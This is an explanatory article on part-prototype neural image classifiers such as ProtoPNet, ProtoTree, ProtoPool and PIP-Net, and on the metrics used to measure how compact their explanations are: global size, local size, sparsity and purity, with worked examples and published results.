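# Measuring how compact a neural classifier's explanation is: global size, local size, sparsity and negative weights

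## How prototype classifiers decide, and what a compact explanation is

A part-prototype model is a neural network that classifies an image by comparing pieces of it with example pieces, called prototypes, that it learned in training. In a bird classifier, a prototype might be a red wing or a hooked beak, shown to the user as one or more small patches from training photographs. The model computes how strongly each prototype appears in a new image, multiplies these values by weights, and adds the results to reach a decision. The prototypes and their weights also serve as the explanation of that decision.

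Most methods for explaining neural networks approximate a finished network's behaviour from outside, for instance with a heatmap. A part-prototype model does not need its final step approximated, because the explanation consists of the quantities that produced the answer. The explanation can still be far too large to read. A model with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes has 400,000 weights connecting them. Researchers therefore use four numbers to report how compact the explanation is: global size, local size, sparsity and the negative-positive reasoning ratio.

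*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) started this line of work by introducing ProtoPNet, a classifier for birds and cars. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 later papers from leading venues, 42 of them about images.

### From an image to a class score

The model begins with a convolutional neural network, which turns the image into a coarse grid called a feature map. In ProtoPNet, an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell, or patch, holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one region of the image.

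In most designs a prototype is a list of numbers of the same length. The model measures the distance between the prototype and each of the 49 patches and converts short distances into high similarities. This gives one similarity map per prototype, a 7 × 7 grid that a user can lay over the photograph to see where the match is. The model keeps only the largest value from each map, called the similarity score. The score doesn't reflect how often a part occurs, so a second visible wheel adds nothing to the score of a wheel prototype.

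The classification layer comes last. It is a table with one weight for every pair of prototype and class. For each class *k* the model computes

score of class *k* = *s*₁*w*₁ₖ + *s*₂*w*₂ₖ + … + *s*ₘ*w*ₘₖ

where *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are the similarity scores of the *m* prototypes and each *w* is the weight that links a prototype to class *k*. The class with the highest score wins. Many models then apply a softmax, a function that turns a set of scores into probabilities that sum to one, but this does not change which class comes first. Chen and colleagues liken the arrangement to a scoring sheet. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, write a range of later models in the same general form; the designs differ mainly in how they measure similarity and how they reduce each map to one number.

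A toy example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose a classifier knows two birds, the cardinal and the blue jay, and has three prototypes. It receives a photograph of a cardinal, and its feature map has just four patches. If the similarity map for the red wing reads 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.0, the similarity score for that prototype is 0.9. The whole calculation needs only this table:

| Prototype | Similarity score in this photo | Weight for cardinal | Weight for blue jay |
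|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 0.9 | 2 | 0 |
| Pointed crest | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue tail | 0.05 | 0 | 2 |

The cardinal class scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.6. The blue jay class scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.9, so the model predicts "cardinal".

The global explanation of this classifier consists of all three prototypes and their six weights, which is the table without its column of similarity scores. It is the same for every photograph. The local explanation covers only this photograph and consists of the red wing and the crest, since the blue tail is barely present. For a photograph of a blue jay, the local explanation would be the crest and the tail. Nauta and Seifert (2023) point out in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* that the local explanation of a part-prototype model is always a subset of the global one.

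It is not obvious how much of the global explanation a local one should include. Dropping the blue tail also drops 0.1 from the blue jay's score, which is harmless here, but Soria and colleagues show why omitting prototypes can matter in other cases. ProtoPNet's designers recommended displaying a fixed number of the highest-scoring prototypes, but nobody knows in advance how many are needed to guarantee the prediction. Suppose the user of the toy classifier sees only the red wing, at 0.9, and knows that nothing else scored higher. The blue tail could also be at 0.9, and the two birds would then tie. Once the user also sees the crest at 0.8, the tail can be at most 0.8, so the blue jay can reach at most 2.4 and the cardinal must win with 2.6. Soria and colleagues use a procedure of this kind, adding prototypes in order of score until only one class can win. A local explanation that lists only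 what is visibly present can be shorter or longer than one built this way.

### Four designs

ProtoPNet gives every class its own fixed set of prototypes. Chen and colleagues used ten per class, or 2,000 for 200 bird species. In the first stage of training, the network learns its features and prototypes together, with penalties that pull at least one patch of each training image towards a prototype of the correct class and keep the image's patches away from prototypes of other classes. The second stage moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training image of its own class, so the model can display the prototype as part of a real photograph. The third stage adjusts only the weights. Similarity scores in this design can be well above 1. For a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the trained model gave a score of 6.499 to a prototypical woodpecker head and 4.392 to a wing.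 The original training procedure does not constrain the weights to be positive, and some of them start out negative, although Elhadri and colleagues describe them as constrained to be positive.

ProtoTree, introduced by Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaces the table of weights with a binary decision tree that has one prototype at each branching point. An image goes right if it contains the prototype and left if it doesn't. Routing is soft during training, so every image travels down both branches, with a larger share on the side that fits better. The leaves hold class probabilities. A tree of height 9 starts with 511 prototypes, and pruning the leaves that barely favour any class leaves about 202 on the bird dataset. After training, the model can follow a single path and reach almost exactly the same answers,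 using 8.3 prototypes on average and never more than nine. The global explanation is then the whole tree, and the local explanation is one path. Because the absence of a prototype also counts as evidence, an image in which the tree finds none of its prototypes still gets a class from the leftmost leaf, which Nauta and Seifert note as an odd consequence of the design.

*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, which keeps the scoring sheet but lets classes share prototypes, because many visual features recur across classes. The prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, for example, are both mostly yellow, and ProtoPNet would have to learn yellow feathers separately for each. ProtoPool has one common pool, of 202 prototypes for the birds, and each class fills up to ten slots from it. At the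 start of training, each slot is spread evenly over the pool. Gumbel-Softmax gradually concentrates it on a single prototype, and a penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of one class. In a car model, nine classes shared one prototype for a convex tailgate. ProtoPool also changes the similarity score to the similarity map's maximum minus its average, so a prototype that matches the whole picture equally well, as a patch of sky might, scores close to zero.

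*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) has no separate prototype vectors. It treats each channel of the feature map (each position in a patch's list of numbers) as a prototype, which gives 768 or 2,048 prototypes, depending on the underlying network. A softmax across the channels makes the values at each patch sum to one, so that ideally one prototype has a value of one and the rest have zero. A prototype's highest value over all patches is its similarity score, which PIP-Net calls the presence score and which lies between 0 and 1. Before the network learns any classes, it trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image, with a penalty whenever corresponding patches in the two copies get different prototypes. This training is meant to ensure that patches with the same prototype also look alike to people.

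PIP-Net's weights are never negative, so a prototype can only add to a class score. An image without any familiar parts gets scores near zero for every class, which the designers interpret as the model abstaining. The number of prototypes is not fixed in advance, so training has to discard the ones the model does not need, but an ordinary softmax on the class scores does little to encourage this. Nauta and colleagues illustrate the problem with class scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.005, 0.983 and 0.012. The probability of the right class is already close to 1, so irrelevant weights that contribute to the other two scores can survive. During training, PIP-Net therefore replaces each score *o* with log(*o*² + 1), which changes the probabilities to about 0.05, 0.85 and 0.11. Raising an already high score then brings little further gain, and cutting needless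 weights brings more. After training, PIP-Net goes back to the plain weighted sum.

### Compactness among the qualities of an explanation

Whether fewer prototypes make a better explanation depends on what a good explanation is. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three offered only hand-picked examples as evidence of quality, and one in five tested the method on users. They also drew on the conceptual literature to list twelve properties worth evaluating, called the Co-12.

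| Dimension | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | How well it separates one outcome from another |
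| Content | Covariate complexity | How hard the features in it are to understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | How large it is |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes information about certainty |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | How well it agrees with prior knowledge |
| User | Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it |

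The argument for compactness is that people can take in only a limited amount of information, so an explanation should be short, sparse and free of repetition. Compactness tends to conflict with completeness, because the surest way to shorten an explanation is to leave things out.

Nauta and Seifert applied the list to part-prototype models. They say the aim of compactness is to avoid overwhelming the user. They do not name a best size, which depends on how many features the task requires and how much time and mental load the user can bear. A birdwatcher checking one identification and an engineer auditing the entire model need explanations of different sizes. Elhadri and colleagues also list the right number of prototypes as an open problem, because a small set is easier to read but a larger one lets the model learn parts that mean more to people.

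A more compact explanation can also be less meaningful. Nauta and Seifert discuss an example from the PIP-Net paper, in which a classifier must detect whether a picture contains a sun or a dog. A model could do this with one prototype that responds to both. It would have half as many prototypes as a model with one for each, but it would be harder to understand. Compactness does not measure this difference in understandability, which falls under covariate complexity and coherence.

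Nauta and colleagues report Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's view that proxy measures, which involve no human subjects, work best after user studies have confirmed that people can interpret the type of model in question. Counts of prototypes and weights are such proxies. They are easy to compute and repeatable, but how far they track people's understanding is an empirical question.

### The four metrics and the datasets behind them

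The PIP-Net paper reported three of the four numbers together: global size, local size and sparsity. Later in 2023 the Co-12 recipe placed the counting of prototypes, local and global, under compactness and recommended checking for redundant prototypes too. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, then built QuanProto, an open-source library of 22 metrics. They took over PIP-Net's three and added the negative-positive reasoning ratio, or NPR. In brief:

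- Global size is the number of prototypes with at least one non-zero class weight.
- Local size is the number of prototypes that count as present for one input, averaged over the test inputs.
- Sparsity is the fraction of weights in the classification layer that are zero or negligibly small.
- NPR is the number of negative class weights divided by the number of positive ones.

The toy classifier has a global size of 3, and its local size for the cardinal photograph is 2. Its sparsity is 33% (two weights out of six), and its NPR is 0 because no weight is negative. A ProtoTree has no table of class weights, so sparsity and NPR do not apply to it.

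The set has not become standard. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) uses global size, sparsity and NPR to assess a new model, but not local size. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), another evaluation framework based on the Co-12, measures compactness only by the total number of prototypes, normalised.

Most of the published results come from a few image collections. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. Both are fine-grained: the classes look much alike, so small parts matter. Schlinge and colleagues added two other collections. From NICO they used the 10 animal classes and split the images so that backgrounds differ between training and testing, which penalises a model that relies on the background. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) covers 50 kinds of animal, but here the model has to predict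 49 visible attributes, several of which can apply to the same picture. Each "class" in the table of weights for AwA2 is therefore an attribute, not a species.

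## Global size: how many prototypes the model uses overall

Global size is the number of prototypes that have at least one non-zero weight in the classification layer. If *w*ⱼₖ is the weight between prototype *j* and class *k*, then

global size = the number of prototypes *j* with *w*ⱼₖ ≠ 0 for at least one class *k*

Suppose the toy bird classifier, which has a global size of 3, also had a slot for a webbed foot, with a weight of 0 for both birds. Its global size would still be 3, because an unused prototype cannot change any class score and a reader of the global explanation can skip it. The pointed crest counts only once, although it has a non-zero weight for both birds. The size of the weights doesn't matter, so a prototype whose only non-zero weight is 0.01 adds as much to the count as one used to decide between twenty classes.

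The definition has to be adapted for ProtoPool. In ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, each row of the weight table belongs to one prototype. ProtoPool's classification layer works on slots, and a separate table, the prototype presence matrix, records which prototype fills which slot. Schlinge and colleagues therefore look for non-zero entries in the presence matrix. Counting those entries would give the number of filled slots, but the value they report for CUB is 205, the number of prototypes in the pool, so they evidently count each prototype once however many slots it fills. This version is slightly more lenient than the original, because a prototype would still count if training pushed all the class weights of its slots to zero.

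### Sizes set in advance and sizes found in training

In the PIP-Net paper, Nauta and colleagues compare six models on birds and cars. They include the four designs already described and ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes in a trained ProtoPNet so that classes share them. PIP-Net appears twice, once with ConvNeXt-tiny as the underlying network and once with the older ResNet-50.

| Model | Where the number comes from | Global size, CUB | Accuracy, CUB | Global size, Cars | Accuracy, Cars |
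|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Ten per class, set in advance | 2,000 | 79.2% | 1,960 | 86.1% |
| ProtoPShare | Merging after training | 400 | 74.7% | 480 | 86.4% |
| ProtoTree | Tree height set in advance, then pruning | 202 | 82.2% | 195 | 86.6% |
| ProtoPool | Pool size set in advance | 202 | 85.5% | 195 | 88.9% |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | Found in training, at most 768 | 495 | 84.3% | 515 | 88.2% |
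| PIP-Net, ResNet | Found in training, at most 2,048 | 731 | 82.0% | 669 | 86.5% |

Judged only on global size and accuracy, ProtoPool is the best model. It ties for the smallest global size and has the highest accuracy on both datasets. PIP-Net uses more than twice as many prototypes, and its accuracy is within about a point of ProtoPool's.

ProtoPNet's designer set the number of prototypes at 2,000, and it would be the same for a badly trained model. PIP-Net's number depends on training. On CUB, the ConvNeXt version kept 64% of its 768 possible prototypes and the ResNet version kept 36% of its 2,048. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, which has only 37 cat and dog breeds, they kept 172 (22%) and 346 (17%). PIP-Net's global size therefore gives some indication of how many parts the task requires, unlike ProtoPNet's.

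ProtoPNet's last training stage penalises non-zero weights, but a prototype stops counting towards global size only when all its weights reach zero. That includes the weight to its own class, which the model relies on. Meinert and colleagues applied such a penalty to ProtoMask, which builds on ProtoPNet, and all 2,000 prototypes remained even though more than 99% of the weights ended at zero. PIP-Net was the only model whose global size fell, both in their experiments and in those of Schlinge and colleagues.

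However, when training determines how many prototypes a model keeps, the number depends on the training set-up. In the ProtoMask experiments, PIP-Net with ResNet-50 kept 1,029 prototypes when the photographs were cropped to the bird and 575 when they were not, compared with 731 in the original paper. The original also used a finer feature map, with 28 × 28 patches instead of 7 × 7. Comparing PIP-Net's size in one paper with another model's size in a second paper therefore partly compares their training set-ups.

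A designer can also limit the number of prototypes and measure the resulting accuracy. *ProtoQuant* (2026) describes a model that takes its prototypes from a learned codebook, and reports accuracy on CUB under different limits on the number of prototypes per class. The version with a fine-tuned codebook kept its full accuracy with ten per class. The version with a frozen codebook had a higher peak accuracy but used its prototypes less efficiently. Classes may share prototypes, so a limit per class is not a global size. Still, a curve of accuracy against the limit is more informative than a single count, because it shows how much accuracy the model loses as the explanation gets shorter.

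### One prototype for two things

For the "sun or dog" task, Nauta and colleagues relabelled clipart scenes of two children. The children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise, so the classes are "sun or dog" and "not (sun or dog)".

To compare a merged prototype with two separate ones, let each prototype respond fully to whatever it stands for, let every weight be 1, and let both models answer "sun or dog" whenever the score exceeds 0.5. The scores are then:

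| Picture contains | One merged prototype | Two separate prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Sun only | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Dog only | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Sun and dog | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Both models classify every picture correctly, and the merged one has the smaller global size. But when a user asks why the merged model classified a picture with a dog in it as "sun or dog", the explanation may match the dog to a patch of sun.

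Training can produce such a prototype because ProtoPNet and ProtoTree assume that images of one class share the same parts. A sun can satisfy ProtoPNet's training penalty in one image, and a dog can satisfy it in another. Because the network learns its features at the same time, it can place suns and dogs close together, and the class labels don't require it to separate them. Nauta and colleagues consider the merger especially likely when training encourages the model to use few prototypes.

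They tested whether this happens to real bird prototypes by measuring purity. CUB includes the centre locations of body parts such as the eye or the wing. For each prototype with a non-zero class weight, they took the ten images with the highest similarity scores and cut out the best-matching 32 × 32 pixel patch from each. They then checked which annotated centres fell inside those patches. If seven of the ten patches contain the centre of the beak and no other part occurs more often, the prototype's purity is 0.7. The model's purity is the average over its prototypes. Using the top ten images for every model avoids the need for a similarity threshold, which would mean something different in each design.

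| Model | Global size, CUB | Purity on test images (± standard deviation across prototypes) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 202 | 0.14 ± 0.16 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 0.36 ± 0.21 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 0.43 ± 0.22 |
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 0.46 ± 0.22 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet | 731 | 0.65 ± 0.25 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 495 | 0.93 ± 0.15 |

Among the four older models, purity rises with size, which Nauta and colleagues attribute to the "sun or dog" problem. The trend rests on only four models, and size seems to account for only part of it. ProtoTree and ProtoPool have the same number of prototypes, but their purity differs by 0.22. ProtoPNet has ten times as many prototypes as ProtoPool, but their purity differs by only 0.10. Going from 400 prototypes to 2,000 raises purity by just 0.03.

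PIP-Net has fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, and they are much purer. This suggests that the trade-off between few prototypes and pure ones comes from the older training methods. PIP-Net is pretrained on altered copies of an image, which teaches it to group patches by appearance before class labels can lead it to put a sun and a dog in the same prototype.

That pretraining shouldn't get all the credit for the purity of 0.93. The older models in this experiment use ResNet, so the like-for-like comparison is between PIP-Net's 0.65 with ResNet and ProtoPNet's 0.46. Switching PIP-Net to ConvNeXt adds another 0.28. Even before learning any classes, the ConvNeXt version had a purity of 0.60, higher than any of the older models reached after full training, while the ResNet version had 0.29. Nauta and colleagues suspect that ConvNeXt helps because its first layer divides the image into patches, and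 that ResNet does worse because it has more possible prototypes and localizes poorly. The comparison doesn't include a ProtoPNet built on ConvNeXt, which would have helped to separate the effect of ConvNeXt from that of the pretraining.

Purity can also be misleading. A prototype for "anything bright blue" makes sense to a person but scores badly because blue occurs on wings, heads and tails. Nauta and Seifert therefore recommend user studies or visual inspection alongside the automatic score. Purity can also be too high. If a merged prototype responds slightly more strongly to suns than to dogs, its top ten patches could all be suns, and its purity would be perfect. A second experiment in the PIP-Net paper is less likely to miss this, because Nauta and colleagues included every patch where a prototype's presence score exceeded 0.5. They used PartImageNet, a collection of 158 classes with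 outlined object parts. The ConvNeXt version had 262 prototypes with an average purity of 92%. Its accuracy was 85%, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt classifier.

### Many prototypes for one thing

A model can also have ten prototypes of the same red wing. Each would be perfectly pure and would add one to the global size. Nauta and Seifert mention a complementary idea from work on clustering, "inverse purity", which duplicates would lower because it requires all patches that show a given concept to fall under a single prototype.

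In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) counted the duplicates in a ProtoPNet with 2,000 bird prototypes and an accuracy of 78.3%. They measured the distance between every two prototypes of the same class, which gave 9,000 pairs across 200 classes. The distance was exactly zero for 63 pairs. For another 93 pairs, involving 164 prototypes, it was below 0.15, the threshold under which they judged prototypes to look alike. Nauta and Seifert put the total at over 200 identical or visually similar prototypes, roughly a tenth of the model's prototypes. The number may well be higher, since the count leaves out lookalikes in different classes, such as the yellow feathers of two warblers.

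Prototypes that look alike can depend on different visual features. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues altered the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of images and recorded how far each prototype's similarity score fell. Among four similar-looking prototypes of the white pelican, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. Most of the 93 similar pairs reacted to the alterations in much the same way and are probably duplicates, but a few reacted very differently and so complement each other.

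Two prototypes that are exact duplicates always have the same similarity score *s*. If their weights for a class are *a* and *b*, together they contribute *sa* + *sb* = *s*(*a* + *b*) to that class's score, so one prototype with the summed weights would give the same class scores. Global size still counts both because both have non-zero weights.

Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, name the large number of prototypes as one reason prototypical-part networks are hard to comprehend. Their appendix explains that exact duplicates arise when ProtoPNet and many of its successors move their prototypes onto training patches, because several prototypes can land on the same patch. The number of prototypes the designer chose is therefore only an upper bound on the number of distinct ones, yet earlier papers usually reported the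 designer's number.

To measure the difference, the researchers compared the number of distinct prototypes at the end with the number at the start in the most accurate tenth of their own models of each type. For ProtoPNet on CUB with ResNet-50, 63% remained. When they replaced the usual distance with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, 29% remained. ProtoTree kept nearly all of its prototypes. These shares allow rough corrections to published figures. For example, ST-ProtoPNet, a later variant, has forty prototypes per class, or nominally 4,800 for the 120 breeds in Stanford Dogs. The corrected estimate for one version is about 2,000.

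A loss of 37% is far more than we would expect from 63 identical pairs. The two groups used different training schedules, so the amount of duplication seems to vary considerably between training runs. The 2,000 in the PIP-Net comparison is best read as an upper limit.

Several designers try to prevent duplicate prototypes during training. ProtoMask, for example, has a penalty that grows when prototypes of the same class lie close together. Global size cannot show whether this penalty works, because the model has 2,000 prototypes with or without duplicates.

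### Prototype sparsity

Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, put uniqueness into the count itself. They present ProtoPNeXt, a framework for building and tuning models of the ProtoPNet family, along with a measure called prototype sparsity. Let *K* be the number of classes, *P* the number of unique prototypes, *N* the number of patches in the feature map and *a* the number of patches that one prototype covers. Then

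prototype sparsity = (*K* + *K*/*N*) / (*P* + *Pa*/*N*)

In most designs a prototype covers one patch, so *a* = 1 and the formula reduces to *K*/*P*, the number of classes per prototype. A bird model with 200 classes and 2,000 unique prototypes scores 200/2,000 = 0.1, and doubling the prototypes would halve the score. A score of 1 means one single-patch prototype per class. The second term in the denominator matters for designs whose prototypes have several parts. With nine patches per prototype on a 7 × 7 map, the score for 2,000 prototypes falls to 0.086 because the user must look at more of each image.

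The measure resembles global size, but it counts duplicate prototypes once, adjusts for the number of classes and gives higher values to smaller models. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with zero weights, unlike sparsity in the PIP-Net sense. Willard and colleagues intended it to run from 0 to 1, and it does as long as every class has its own prototype. When classes share prototypes, the score can exceed 1. For example, the appendix to the cosine paper lists ProtoTrees with 198 prototypes for 200 bird classes and a score of 1.01.

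A merged sun-and-dog prototype would improve this score as well. Willard and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging the score with two other measures. Consistency is how regularly a prototype responds to the same body part, and stability is how little its response changes when noise is added to the image. They then searched for training settings that maximise accuracy multiplied by this average. With ResNet-50 on CUB, this search raised the average from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100 and lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 86.2%, compared with a search for accuracy alone. The resulting model has 253 prototypes, slightly more than one per species. Across the networks and prototype types they tried, accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points.

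So at least some of the usual 2,000 prototypes are unnecessary. It is less certain how much clearer the smaller models are. According to the appendix to the cosine paper, the joint search affected prototype sparsity so strongly because sparsity varied more between models than the other two measures did. Willard and colleagues say that the equal weighting may not suit every task and that the three measures leave out other desirable qualities.

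Smaller models aren't always less accurate. In the cosine experiments, the ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 that did best on validation images with the usual distance had 1,682 distinct prototypes and 84.5% test accuracy. With cosine similarity, the best one had 829 prototypes and 86.5% accuracy. Among models of the same kind, the more accurate ones still tended to have more prototypes, though cosine similarity weakened that tendency.

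### Size and uniqueness in breast-cancer models

Another way to detect repetition is to use labels from an outside authority to identify what each prototype shows. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) does this for mammograms, using radiological labels for abnormalities, such as an oval mass with a sharply defined margin. The dataset it uses, CBIS-DDSM, contains 132 such categories.

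Their "global prototypes" measure is identical to global size. Their "sparsity ratio" is the share of prototype slots whose weights are all zero, so it restates global size as a fraction and is again different from the share of zero weights. The rest of the framework looks at what the counted prototypes contain. They call a prototype relevant if at least one of its ten best-matching patches covers the centre of a labelled abnormality, and assign it the category that occurs most often among those patches. Four of their measures follow:

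- Relevance is the number of relevant prototypes divided by the global size.
- Specialization is the average purity of the relevant prototypes.
- Uniqueness is the number of different categories found, divided by the number of relevant prototypes.
- Coverage is the number of different categories found, divided by all 132.

Three models were trained: ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++. BRAIxProtoPNet++ extends ProtoPNet for mammograms and takes each prototype from a different training image. The results are averages over three runs.

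| Model | Global size | Relevance | Uniqueness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 400 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| BRAIxProtoPNet++ | 400 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| PIP-Net | 90 ± 83 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

About two thirds of the prototypes in each model are not associated with any labelled abnormality. Some show normal tissue or the black background, but they still count towards global size because their weights are non-zero. PIP-Net averages 90 prototypes on mammograms, with a standard deviation nearly as large, whereas on birds its size varied by about six prototypes between runs. A single run would therefore be weak evidence of how compact the method is on mammograms.

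PIP-Net scores best on uniqueness, but Pathak and colleagues warn that a small model can easily get a high score. A model with one relevant prototype would have a perfect uniqueness of 1. In one PIP-Net run, 16 of 48 prototypes were relevant and covered 10 categories of abnormality, for a uniqueness of 10/16, or 0.63. In one BRAIxProtoPNet++ run, 135 of 400 were relevant and covered 33 categories, for a uniqueness of 33/135, or 0.24. The BRAIxProtoPNet++ prototypes were far more repetitive but covered over three times as many categories. The missing categories could matter more to a radiologist than the repetition, so Pathak and colleagues advise reading uniqueness together with relevance and coverage.

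## Local size: how many prototypes count for one input

Local size is the number of prototypes that matter for one input. To explain why PIP-Net called one photograph a cardinal, for example, it counts only the prototypes that matter for that photograph, not all 495. Every prototype gets a similarity score for every image, so the measure needs a rule for how high the score must be and whether the prototype must also have a class weight that can affect the result. Research groups have chosen different rules. For PIP-Net with the same underlying network and the same bird dataset, one paper gives a local size of 12 and another gives 68.

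### Rules for counting

Nauta and colleagues count a prototype if its similarity score is above 0.1 and it is relevant to some class:

local size for image *x* = the number of prototypes *j* with *s*ⱼ(*x*) > 0.1 and *w*ⱼₖ ≠ 0 for at least one class *k*

A narrower count includes only prototypes with a non-zero weight for the predicted class. On CUB, PIP-Net with ConvNeXt averages 10 prototypes by the wider count and 4 by the narrower one. With ResNet, it averages 12 and 5. The narrower count covers the parts that contributed to the predicted class's score, while the wider count also includes parts that contributed to other classes' scores. A user needs those additional parts to see why the model did not choose the other classes.

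In QuanProto, Schlinge and colleagues first divide every score by the highest score for that image:

local size for image *x* = the number of prototypes *j* with *s*ⱼ(*x*) / max *s*(*x*) > 0.1

The cut-off is a tenth of the image's highest score, so the same rule can be used for models with different scales. PIP-Net's scores never exceed 1, whereas ProtoPNet gave a woodpecker's head a score of 6.499. The printed formula runs over all prototypes and does not check class weights.

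ProtoTree needs no threshold because its local size is the length of one path, which averages 8.3 on CUB and 8.5 on Cars. This length includes prototypes that the image does not match. If an image matches two of the eight prototypes on its path, its local size is still 8, although the explanation can point to only two places in the image.

Users often see fewer prototypes than any of these rules would count. Schlinge and colleagues base their measures of prototype quality on the five highest-scoring prototypes per image, because explanations usually display only a few. That number is a display choice and can stay at five whether the model relied on five prototypes or hundreds.

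The following invented scores show how the two threshold rules differ. They are for a PIP-Net trained to recognize cardinals and blue jays, given a blurry photograph of a cardinal.

| Prototype | Score | Score ÷ highest score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for blue jay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 |
| Pointed crest | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Green leaf | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
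| Blue tail | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 | 2 |
| Black mask | 0.09 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| Webbed foot | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The PIP-Net rule gives a local size of 3, counting the wing, the crest and the tail. For the predicted class alone, it gives 2. The QuanProto formula gives 5, because dividing by 0.60 raises the black mask above the threshold and the formula also counts the leaf, which has no influence on either class.

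The relative rule is more lenient than the absolute one when the highest score is below 1, and stricter when it is above 1. For the woodpecker, the relative cut-off would be about 0.65, so a prototype scoring 0.5 would count only under the absolute rule. The relative rule always counts at least one prototype, since the highest score divided by itself is 1. PIP-Net may find no relevant prototype in a picture of something unfamiliar, in which case its explanation is as compact as possible, with a local size of 0, but it doesn't classify the picture.

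### When small scores still affect the decision

PIP-Net's threshold of 0.1 is part of the model. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues specify in *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* that the trained model ignores presence scores below 0.1 when it classifies an image. In the example, the black mask would therefore add nothing to the cardinal's score. A local explanation that leaves it out is still exact, because the listed prototypes account for all of every class score.

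ProtoPNet has no such cut-off. It turns the distance *d* between a patch and a prototype into a similarity of log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The similarity shrinks as the distance grows but never reaches zero. At a squared distance of 20, it is still about 0.05. Every prototype therefore has a positive score for every image, and every prototype with a non-zero weight affects the sum.

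ProtoPNet's local size on CUB is 2,000 in one paper and about 1,348 in another because the papers count prototypes differently. Nauta and colleagues set local size equal to global size, as they also do for ProtoPShare and ProtoPool. Schlinge and colleagues apply their relative threshold, which excludes 652 low-scoring prototypes on average, although the model still uses them in its predictions.

In an extreme, invented case, one prototype scores 5 and has a weight of 1 for class A, while eleven others score 0.48 each and have a weight of 1 for class B. Class B wins by 5.28 to 5, but the cut-off is 0.5, so the local explanation would contain only the prototype for the losing class. Real models are unlikely to be this lopsided, but a thresholded list for ProtoPNet is still a summary of the calculation, and its accuracy depends on what the omitted scores add up to.

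Comparing ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes with PIP-Net's 4 or 5 is also harsh, because the 2,000 cover evidence for all 200 species. If training had removed every weight between a prototype and species other than its own, only 10 of ProtoPNet's prototypes would count for the predicted class.

### Why PIP-Net has a local size of 12 in one paper and 68 in another

Both figures are for PIP-Net with ResNet-50 on CUB. The definitions differ, and so do the trained models, so several causes could be at work. The results that Schlinge and colleagues report for PIP-Net on all four of their datasets help to separate them:

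| Dataset | Global size | Local size | Local size as a share of global size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 858 | 67.7 | 8% |
| Cars | 514 | 69.0 | 13% |
| NICO | 214 | 70.8 | 33% |
| AwA2 | 206 | 70.4 | 34% |

The global size falls by three quarters from the first row to the last, while the local size barely changes. If local size counted only prototypes with a non-zero class weight, we would expect it to fall too. An average animal photograph in NICO would also contain a third of all the parts the model uses, which would be odd. The pattern makes more sense if the count includes unused prototypes, as the printed formula does. PIP-Net started with 2,048 possible prototypes on every dataset, and the local sizes of 68 to 71 are all about 3.4% of that.

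Unused prototypes can still have high scores. PIP-Net's prototype values at each patch sum to one, so even a patch of sky or foliage has to activate at least one prototype. Training can reduce a foliage prototype's class weights to zero, but the prototype still responds to leaves.

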